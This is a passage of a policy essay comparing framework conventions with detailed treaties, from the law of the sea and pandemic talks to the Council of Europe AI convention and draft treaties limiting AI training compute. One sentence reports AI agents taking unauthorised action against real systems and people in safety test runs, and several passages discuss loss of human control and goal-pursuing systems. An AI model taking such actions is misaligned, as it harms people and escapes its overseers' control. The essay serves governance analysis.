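| Simplified procedure | Open to most provisions, but one objection within a year defeats the proposal, and states must still ratify | Open only to the annexes, but an objection leads to a vote, and no ratification is necessary |
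| Other ways to adapt | Court rulings, outside standards, further agreements | Decisions of the parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails |

Governments have never formally amended the law of the sea convention. Amendments generally need ratification by two thirds of the parties, currently about 115, so even an uncontroversial one could take many years to enter into force. Treves writes that the convention "prefers stability to adaptability". This suits a package deal, because if a majority could easily change the width of the economic zone, the naval powers could no longer be sure of what they had received in return for accepting the zone.

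For some subjects, the drafters avoided the problem by referring to standards set elsewhere. On pollution from ships, for example, coastal states may enforce "generally accepted international rules and standards", most of which come from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. When governments tighten those standards, the duties under the convention change without any change to its text.

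The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its basic ban almost impossible to amend, but a simplified procedure makes its lists of chemicals fairly easy to update. This procedure does not cover the rules on challenge inspections, since governments would hardly have accepted such inspections if others could later make them more intrusive. Parties can also vote on how to apply the existing text. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, over Russia's strong opposition. In 2021 they voted 85 to 10 that police may not spray certain drugs that act on the brain, which some governments had regarded as permitted law enforcement. Russia could have blocked both decisions under a consensus rule.

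The two treaties became detailed for nearly opposite reasons. The law of the sea covered so much that almost every state had something to gain, and governments had already learned from repeated fishing disputes how harmful it was to have no agreed rules. But that breadth also brought in seabed mining, which delayed most industrial countries' membership by more than a decade. The chemical weapons treaty had a narrow subject and a shared aim, and the two leading powers had concluded that they could do without the weapons.

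The law of the sea convention has also become a framework for later treaties. In 1995 governments adopted an agreement on fish stocks that cross national limits, and it took effect in 2001. They adopted another in 2023, on protecting marine life in international waters, and it took effect in January 2026. States outside the convention can join either agreement, as the United States did when it ratified the one on fish stocks in 1996.

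## Pandemics, tax, plastics and business conduct: the same choice in current negotiations

Governments are still arguing over what form a treaty should take. In four current negotiations, they have handled the most divisive issue in each differently.

| Subject | Talks began | Hardest issue | How negotiators handled it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 2021 | Sharing pathogens and vaccines | Left it to an annex, which they must adopt before any state can sign | Agreement adopted in 2025, annex unfinished |
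| Tax | 2025 | Taxing services sold from abroad | Put it in a protocol and are drafting it alongside the convention | Drafts of all three texts under negotiation |
| Plastics | 2022 | Limits on production | Kept it in a single text | No agreement, talks due to resume in March 2027 |
| Business and human rights | 2014 | Victims' access to courts | Kept it in a single text, though some want a framework | No agreement after twelve sessions |

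### A pandemic agreement that no state can sign yet

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other countries responded with travel bans. A few days later, WHO's member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. Their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO.

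Under the agreement's central bargain, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output available to WHO, with at least 10 per cent as a donation. Negotiators put these figures in the agreement but could not settle how the system would work, so they left that to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing".

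Under its terms, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it enters into force only after 60 states have then ratified it. Even the duties that governments settled in 2025 are therefore not yet binding, whereas a framework convention can take effect while states are still negotiating a protocol.

The rule protects both sides of the exchange. If the rest of the agreement took effect first, countries with large drug industries would have less reason to make concessions on vaccines, and countries that expect outbreaks would have less reason to promise to share their samples. Because the annex will be part of the agreement, a state that ratifies must accept both, whereas it could join the agreement and refuse a protocol.

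The Assembly wanted the annex by May 2026, but negotiators missed that deadline. For much of the talks, they have disagreed about whether companies must sign contracts before they receive genetic data, and whether databases must identify their users. Developing countries fear that without these conditions companies will take the data and owe nothing, while richer countries fear that the conditions will slow research. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, that in September 2026 the negotiators also failed to agree on which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would sit on an advisory group. A few delegations told Third World Network that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

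That month one of the agreement's architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the original talks, then joined the leadership of the annex negotiations (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two weeks of meetings in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to adopt the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, the first signature will come two years after the agreement was adopted.

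WHO's members changed another set of pandemic rules much faster. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. No country had to ratify the changes, because not objecting counted as consent. But the regulations place no obligation on manufacturers comparable to the 20 per cent share, so the faster procedure explains only part of the difference in speed.

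The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is outside the pandemic agreement. Its absence may damage the agreement less than it would an ordinary treaty, because WHO would sign contracts directly with manufacturers. An American company could in principle take part without its government, if it valued access to the pathogens more than the vaccines it had to share.

### A tax convention and two protocols at once

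Most international tax rules are in thousands of treaties between pairs of countries. Under a typical treaty, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office or factory. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) notes that a digital company can now earn a large income from a country's customers without such a base. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a reform through the OECD, but the reform stalled, and many developing countries thought it neglected their interests. African governments, led by Nigeria, took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2022.

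*The United Nations Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation in The Making* (Grau Ruiz, 2025) records that governments first debated whether to write the tax convention before its protocols or all of them together. In a resolution at the end of 2024, the United Nations General Assembly told a committee to draft a framework convention and "two early protocols simultaneously". The committee must hold at least three sessions a year from 2025 to 2027 and deliver all three texts in the autumn of 2027. According to the United Nations' *Background presentation by the Secretariat* (2024), "early" refers only to when governments write the protocols.

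The General Assembly itself chose the subject of one protocol, the taxation of services that companies sell across borders. At its first meeting, in February 2025, the committee had to choose the other from among the digital economy, illicit financial flows, very rich individuals and tax disputes. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), delegates quickly chose tax disputes, which one country called the "least controversial" choice. Brazil objected that a protocol on disputes would not help countries raise revenue, and the Philippines called the subject a tool rather than a substantive theme. The committee left the other three subjects for possible later protocols.

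The United States walked out on the first day of that meeting. In *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, its representative, Shrier (2025), called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach", said the United States would oppose the results and invited others to join it. No other delegation followed, according to IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation. The United States had been one of eight countries to vote against the committee's terms of reference in August 2024, when 110 voted in favour, according to Regfollower. Bajpai lists the other seven as Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

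Those who stayed argued mostly about voting. France and four other European countries proposed that the committee decide by consensus, and lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. The committee then adopted the United Nations' *Draft decision submitted by the Chair* (2025), which requires delegates to try in good faith to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt a protocol by two thirds of those voting. The convention needs only a simple majority, under the General Assembly's ordinary rules, so the higher threshold applies to the texts with the most specific duties. Japan dissociated itself from the decision and said it would reconsider taking part. South Korea warned that countries would probably not approve a framework adopted without consensus.

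The committee has kept to its timetable so far. Its leaders published drafts of all three texts in July 2026, and governments negotiated over them in August, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, says in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* that the revised draft meets some governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open. The sixth session, in Nairobi, runs until 10 December, and three more are due in 2027.

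Eighteen months from the committee's first meeting to draft protocols is quick. Governments took at least seven years to agree on each of the biodiversity, liability and Caspian protocols, though a draft is much less than an agreement. Parallel drafting should also avoid the wait for detailed rules that delayed Kyoto.

But it has not made the convention itself specific. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, says the articles on the fair division of taxing rights, the very rich and illicit financial flows still need practical rules. These overlap heavily with the subjects the committee passed over when it chose tax disputes for a protocol. The protocols cover what governments thought they could finish by 2027, and the rest of the convention could still be left without practical rules.

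The absence of the United States also limits the protocol on services, because many of the companies it would affect are American. Two countries that both join can change the rules between them, and some governments want the convention to require its parties to renegotiate their existing tax treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. But a protocol cannot change a party's treaty with the United States unless the United States agrees. Countries without such a treaty can already tax American services under their own laws, but those that have done so through special taxes on digital companies have come into conflict with the American government.

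### Plastics: one text and a dispute over its scope

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss the environment, called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024, covering the "full life cycle" of plastics. For the first negotiating session, the UN Environment Programme prepared a paper on possible structures, including a framework convention with protocols and a single convention with control measures in annexes. Negotiators worked on a single text.

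About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to deal with the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, since most plastic comes from oil and gas. The United States would rather improve waste management and reuse. The two sides failed to agree at Busan in December 2024 and again at Geneva in August 2025 (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*).

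The chair of the Geneva talks, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a draft on 13 August that contained no limits on plastic production. Dozens of governments rejected it as a basis for further work. Early on 15 August, after the talks had run past their deadline, he issued another draft, which acknowledged that current levels of production and consumption were unsustainable but still set no limit. Delegates did not accept that draft as a starting point either, and the session ended without an agreed text.

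Some participants and commentators have suggested settling for a thinner plastics treaty that its parties could strengthen later, as governments did for ozone. The countries that want limits on production had already offered to postpone part of the question. At Busan, Panama proposed, with the support of about 100 countries, that the treaty require the first conference of the parties to adopt a global target for reducing production, instead of setting one itself. The oil producers refused even that, so the dispute is about whether the treaty should deal with production at all. A framework can postpone that question only if its scope is wide enough to include production later.

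The latest proposal might exclude plastic production from the treaty. Julio Cordano of Chile became chair of the talks in February 2026 (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026) and has met privately with the heads of delegations. In August he published a guide for negotiators, which campaigners said weakened key measures (SEJ, *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'*, 2026). A revised version, out by early December, includes a new article on the treaty's scope. It offers delegates wording to exclude either the production of new plastic or just the level of production (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report). It also says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", a phrase that Cordano says does not cover plastic products.

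*A Gut Punch*, a press release from the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, condemns the new text for giving up on reducing plastics. Cordano replies that a treaty must be acceptable to everyone, and the guide is only a set of options. But the article on scope matters more than the other options might suggest, because it could limit later protocols. The ozone convention's broad wording left room for HFCs, but if the plastics treaty expressly excluded production, its parties would have to amend the treaty before they could add a protocol on production.

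The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The negotiators have always worked by consensus. In 2023 they spent much of a session in Paris arguing over whether they could vote, and never settled the question. Since the failure at Geneva, campaigners have urged the countries that want limits to force a vote or write their own treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines.

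### Business and human rights: the case for each form

In 2011 the UN endorsed Guiding Principles on how governments and companies should prevent and remedy human rights abuses by business, for example in factories that supply foreign brands. The principles are not binding, and since 2014 a UN working group has been writing a treaty to make companies' duties enforceable. Successive drafts would require states to make companies check for abuses (due diligence) and to help victims bring claims in court.

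Western industrial countries mostly opposed the project. In October 2021 the United States joined the talks for the first time and said it was open to "a legally binding framework agreement" based on the Guiding Principles. Völkerrechtsblog's *Framing Business & Human Rights?* (2022) introduced essays by legal scholars who disagreed about this idea.

Claire Methven O'Brien, who had drafted a framework convention herself, made the strongest argument for using one. She argued that methods of regulating companies' conduct were still changing, so a detailed treaty could soon be obsolete. Later events partly support her. The EU adopted a due diligence law in 2024, then narrowed it before it applied to any company. A treaty modelled on the 2024 version would have been out of step with EU law within two years. But the EU narrowed the law mainly because businesses complained about cost, not because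 it had learned a better method. A treaty might have made the law harder to narrow, which the treaty's supporters would count as a benefit.

Lucas Roorda argues more narrowly that the draft's attempt to harmonise the rules on which country's courts may hear a case could create more problems than it solves. He would turn the draft into a framework with an explicit commitment to write protocols on particular obstacles that victims face. That commitment would help with the usual weakness of a framework, but only before ratification.

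*Unpacking the Potentials of a Framework Agreement on Business and Human Rights* (Giulia Botta, Völkerrechtsblog, 2022) supports a framework as a way out of the deadlock. Botta uses another scholar's description of it as a "hard law instrument with a soft law content". It could, for instance, require every party to adopt a national plan for applying the Guiding Principles, which only 30 countries had done by 2022. She concedes that the deadlock might reappear in the protocols.

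Tara Van Ho argued that governments should keep working on the detailed draft. She thought the American proposal was meant to undermine the treaty, and she saw little reason to weaken the text for the United States, whose legal and political system would keep it from ratifying any version. The country's record on climate treaties makes that prediction plausible. Even if she is right about the United States, a framework might attract European governments, whose participation might be worth a concession.

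Cassel and Ramasastry, quoted in another essay on Völkerrechtsblog, raise a related objection. They wrote that a framework would probably not, at first, provide what supporters of a treaty mainly want: enforceable accountability for companies and effective remedies for victims. The stalled liability protocols on hazardous waste and industrial accidents suggest that this gap could last a long time. Putting rules on accountability and remedies in the main treaty would not necessarily help, because the companies' home countries could then reject the whole treaty.

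A thin framework would also add less here than it did for ozone or climate, since the Guiding Principles already set out the general aims. It would mainly add binding national plans and a conference of the parties. These are modest gains, but the detailed draft has produced no binding rules after twelve years. The twelfth session opened in Geneva in October 2026, according to Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*.

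### When tying issues together works

A package deal works only if each side wants something in it badly enough to concede the rest, as naval powers wanted passage through straits. The oil producers in the plastics talks want nothing comparable. They can improve waste management at home without a treaty, so they lose very little if a session fails. The home countries of large companies are in much the same position in the talks on business and human rights.

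The pandemic talks are more promising in this respect, because each side controls something the other needs. Keeping pathogens and vaccines in one annex preserves that trade but delays everything else in the agreement. The delay has probably done moderate harm so far, since most of the other duties are soft, but the harm would look much larger if a new pandemic began before the agreement took effect.

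The tax protocols also contain a possible trade. Developing countries would gain revenue from the services protocol, while companies and their home governments would gain certainty from the disputes protocol. But states can ratify each protocol separately, so a rich country could join the disputes protocol and refuse the services protocol. Negotiators could prevent this by opening each protocol only to states that also join the other, though some states might then join neither.

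The tax talks have also moved faster than the plastics talks because of their voting rule, which is unrelated to the use of protocols. Tax negotiators can outvote a minority, and the United States could not stop them by objecting or by leaving. Under the same rule, the roughly 100 countries that want a plastics treaty to address production could probably have adopted a single text with binding limits, though they would still have had to decide whether a treaty without the main oil producers was worth having.

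## Framework conventions for AI: the Council of Europe treaty and the proposals for a global one

The first binding treaty on AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, only the European Union has ratified it, and it does not yet bind anyone. Researchers have proposed a separate, global convention with stricter rules on the most dangerous systems, and in September 2026 Singapore asked the UN to consider one.

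### General duties and a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019. It launched negotiations in spring 2022, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. Eleven non-member states also took part, including Canada, Japan and the United States. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

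The convention aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of its duties, as printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" on matters such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. The word "maintain" lets a government meet a duty with laws it already has. None of these duties includes a number or a deadline, and some are weaker still. For example, governments must only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

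The article on remedies is firmer. People whose rights an AI system has affected must be able to complain to an authority and must have enough information to contest the decision. An outsider could check whether a country has such a procedure. But the article applies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require remedies. Governments must also have measures to identify and reduce harm, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system is first used. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, but it requires governments to consider whether some need a ban.

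These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with the United States and other governments that wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector. A state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, which it had already adopted in June 2024, so for the EU the convention looks shallow in the sense used here.

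The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For the most capable models, this last exclusion may matter most. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. A company could therefore train a dangerous model before the convention applied. The exception for testing might still cover incidents such as the nineteen cases that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people during ten test runs.

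### A conference of the parties but no planned protocols

Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will discuss how it is working, recommend interpretations and consider additions or amendments. The Council's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary or when a majority of the parties ask for one, so there is no fixed annual session. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. The same requirement for consensus has left the climate convention without a general voting rule.

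In the preamble, governments note the convention's "framework character" and accept that "further instruments" may supplement it. The articles don't provide for protocols, name subjects for them or set a timetable. The lack of a protocol clause makes little legal difference. The European air pollution convention had none either, and the Council of Europe often adds protocols to its treaties. The Netherlands signed a fourth additional protocol to the European extradition convention in November 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The missing timetable is the bigger weakness, as the slow biodiversity and Caspian protocols suggest.

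The other ways to make new rules are limited. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, and the convention has no technical annexes that the parties could update more simply. The remaining option is recommendations on interpretation, which, like the tobacco guidelines, can only clarify existing duties.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Twenty states and the EU have signed, most recently Albania in June 2026, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification counts as one for all 27 of its members, since none has signed separately, and it does not count toward the three member states because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members such as Norway,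 Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

General duties are supposed to make ratification easy, so this is a slow start. The tobacco convention entered into force in under two years, though it needed far more ratifications and many of its duties were much more specific. Part of the delay may be a good sign if governments are changing their laws before they ratify. For example, participants at a conference in Zurich in September 2026 were due to discuss how Switzerland could implement and ratify the AI convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

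The membership is also uneven. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but the United States has signed and not ratified, and China took no part in the talks. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven outside negotiators were Latin American, and that none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. States that did not negotiate the convention need the unanimous consent of the parties to join it. Villalobos and Maas expect many of them to stay out anyway. They cite the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention, which India declined to sign partly because it had no say in the text.

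### Whether the convention is too general

Villalobos and Maas also criticise the convention's content, finding that most of its duties repeat established international rules, that it pays too little attention to the most advanced models, and that its exceptions leave large gaps. The text supports their criticism. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that infers how to produce predictions, content or decisions, but no article singles out general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. A government that ratifies the convention does not have to impose any particular requirement on the companies that develop these models.

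National law mostly doesn't fill this gap. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading developer, covering risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. In most of these places, a government that joined the convention and merely maintained its existing measures would impose very few duties on developers.

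The Council of Europe says it kept the convention technology-neutral so that it would "stand the test of time". This is reasonable for duties such as non-discrimination, which governments don't have to rewrite whenever a new model comes out. The general definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention has also lasted well, but it comes with a complete ban, lists of chemicals and inspections, none of which has an equivalent in the AI convention.

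A better defence is that the Council wrote a human rights treaty and should not be blamed for failing to prevent catastrophes. If so, the rules on dangerous models will have to come from somewhere else. Protocols to this convention would suit them poorly, because the convention excludes national defence and most research, and many of the states whose consent matters did not help write it.

### Nine possible protocols for a global convention

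The most detailed plan for a global framework is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their convention would contain a shared objective, a set of principles and a conference of the parties. To reach agreement quickly, they would leave most other institutions to protocols. They suggest nine subjects for protocols, but they call the list illustrative and think separate treaties might suit some subjects better.

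| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Sharing the benefits | Access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; sharing of the income from AI |
| Reducing the risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation and freedom of thought; military use |
| Making decisions | Legitimate decisions about future AI; worldwide reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

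They would start with public safety, meaning mainly the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. They argue that either could kill millions or even billions of people and might become possible within a few years or less. They also expect agreement to be easier on safety than on the other subjects, because every society wants to avoid a catastrophe. This last argument is the weakest, since governments also shared an interest in avoiding dangerous climate change and still disagreed for decades about who should accept limits.

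The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world as a whole.

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions, so each government decides for itself |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist |

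A political council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would assess which systems exceed each threshold. An agency would set standards for licences and monitor compliance, a single laboratory would develop the restricted systems, and another body would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues limit the riskier work to one laboratory because companies or countries racing each other might neglect safety.

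The commission would update its assessments as the technology changed, so the rules for a type of system could become stricter or looser without a new treaty. If safety research went well and progress was slow, few systems would need to go to the laboratory. If capabilities grew quickly and nobody knew how to control the systems, even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

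This scheme depends entirely on the risk assessments, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for them are at an early stage. They would have the council rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree. A disputed estimate could then shut down a company's main product, so governments would have strong reasons to fight over who sits on the commission. European governments did accept limits based on shared calculations of air pollution, but only after years of measuring it together.

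The convention would also require much less of governments than the safety protocol. A government could ratify the convention, perhaps join the protocols on benefits, and refuse the one on safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first, but they want it to apply to every country eventually, since one country outside it could endanger the rest. They leave open how to persuade the others to join.

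### A framework that spans rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas want a framework convention mainly to stop AI law from splitting into an American-led regime on model safety and a Chinese-led one on sharing the benefits. A common convention could include both priorities as vague duties that later protocols would specify. They see these priorities in two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, an American one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity.

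They cite the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons as a framework that bridged a similar divide during the Cold War. It gave the rivals a common forum, but in November 2026 Russia and the United States used that forum to stop the other parties from starting negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The European air pollution convention, which also included both sides, is more encouraging because it led to real limits.

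The split could also reappear inside the framework. Villalobos and Maas accept that a regime becomes less coherent if states ratify different protocols. If America's allies joined only the safety protocol and China's partners joined only the one on benefits, the world would still have two regimes, although they would share a secretariat. Drafters could tie the two protocols together, as the tax negotiators also could, but they would give up some of the flexibility meant to attract both sides.

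Villalobos and Maas want the convention itself to include firm duties wherever states already agree, so that the framework is not empty. They give ambitious examples, such as a ban on developing highly advanced systems that can make long-range plans, that may pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse on a large scale. As evidence of common ground, they point to the UN resolutions and to a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds of AI should be off limits. But agreeing that AI should be safe falls far short of agreeing on a ban. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted that by 2024 developers were already trying to build agents that plan and pursue goals with little supervision. A ban on long-range planning would therefore affect a product that companies badly want to sell.

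They also want an existing or new international body to be able to carry out inspections to check compliance from the start. If governments won't accept a full system, the convention could set up a basic one that the conference of the parties could expand without a new protocol. This is probably their most useful suggestion, because it avoids the second round of ratification that has held up so many protocols. However, the chemical weapons negotiations suggest that governments might still hesitate to ratify if a later conference could make the inspections more intrusive.

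The nine subjects from Cass-Beggs and colleagues would be an obvious starting point for the suggested list of required protocols, which might have deadlines, but negotiating all nine at once would strain most foreign ministries. A shorter list, with the safety and benefit-sharing protocols due on the same date, would give both blocs a reason to keep to the timetable.

Economic incentives are meant to persuade countries to ratify. Parties could restrict access to their markets to countries that meet international standards for managing AI risks. They could also share some benefits of AI only with countries that follow the rules, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power. The ozone treaties suggest that such measures can work. But the pressure would fall mostly on countries that need foreign AI. The United States and China have large markets and leading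 developers of their own, so they would lose least by staying out. If only one of them joined, the incentives could even deepen the division between their blocs by cutting off the other's partners.

Villalobos and Maas also argue that a framework suits a technology whose risks are still uncertain. Other authors have responded to the same risks by drafting single detailed treaties.

### A UN roadmap with annexes

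Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes one document with six annexes. They wrote it for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, with funding from Norway. The Global Dialogue is a yearly UN forum that the General Assembly created in August 2025, and it was due to first meet in Geneva in July 2026.

Their document, a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", would have annexes on testing the most advanced models, protecting public information, access to computing power, government use of AI, making national rules compatible, and coordinating international bodies. They propose 24 months of consultation, expert work and drafting, after which the text would go to the General Assembly.

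Camelli and de Mooij present this proposal as a roadmap rather than a treaty, although it looks like a single text with annexes, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. One annex is a declaration, another a set of guidelines, and a third a paper of options by the UN Secretary-General. The forum is for discussion and has no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because no state would have to ratify the Roadmap, it could be ready much sooner than a convention, but the testing framework would depend on the goodwill of the companies that own the models.

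Camelli and de Mooij defend their design by arguing that work on climate, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into a single agreement with annexes. The pandemic agreement is a doubtful example, because states cannot sign it until its one unfinished annex is complete. A non-binding roadmap has no such restriction, so governments could adopt the easier annexes first. It might be most useful as preparation for a treaty, because shared tests for advanced models would give later negotiators some of the common evidence that ozone and air pollution negotiators had.

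### Singapore's idea and the politics around it

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports the speech in detail. Balakrishnan did not offer a draft text or say which rules would go into the convention and which into protocols. In his own UN speech, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI.

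Balakrishnan was more specific about the safeguards. He wanted rigorous testing before companies release a system, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He suggested that the world might also need an institution to set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for communications and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. His idea therefore differs from the laboratory scheme and the proposed bans described above, which would both stop companies from developing some systems.

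In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The signatories, which include Singapore, call for governments to replace companies' self-regulation of the most advanced models with binding international oversight. Either a framework convention or a single detailed treaty could provide this oversight, so the declaration doesn't settle which form the rules should take.

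Some analysts doubt that states like these can achieve much. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. They also cite a Chatham House study, which concluded that meaningful coordination would become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Schwab and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They doubt that such countries, acting individually, can write treaties that constrain the leading companies, but think they can build what a treaty would need, such as testing bodies and channels for reporting incidents.

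The rival regimes that Villalobos and Maas feared may already be forming. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 states now belong to it. Its members can also join a UN convention, so the organisation signals a risk of a split rather than proving one. But the longer each group of states works through its own institutions, the more institutions a common framework will have to accommodate.

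Supporters of Singapore's idea would probably need a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. The Assembly can pass one by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. The Assembly could also decide the treaty's form in advance, as it did for climate change, and ask for the first protocols at the same time as the convention, as it did for tax.

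## Drafts of a single detailed AI treaty

Singapore has called for a convention but has not offered a text. Researchers who expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous have been drafting treaties with numerical limits since 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed draft, which is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

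### Limits on training, chips and research

The first of the draft's fifteen articles bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. Because nobody knows how close a given system is to superintelligence, parties must also stop activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft applies this rule by limiting training, the process by which developers adjust a model's parameters using large amounts of data. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips carry out.

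| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, except for safe uses such as medical technology that a technical body exempts |

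The upper limit on training compute is low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times the limit. People could keep using these models, but the treaty would ban training new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

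Developers also improve their models by finding better methods. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft therefore restricts research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to manufacture them. It also restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored sites. Parties may not fund, publish or teach research in the prohibited categories. The draft does not restrict work on specific applications, such as drug discovery.

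To enforce the training limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The reason for this number is a simple sum:

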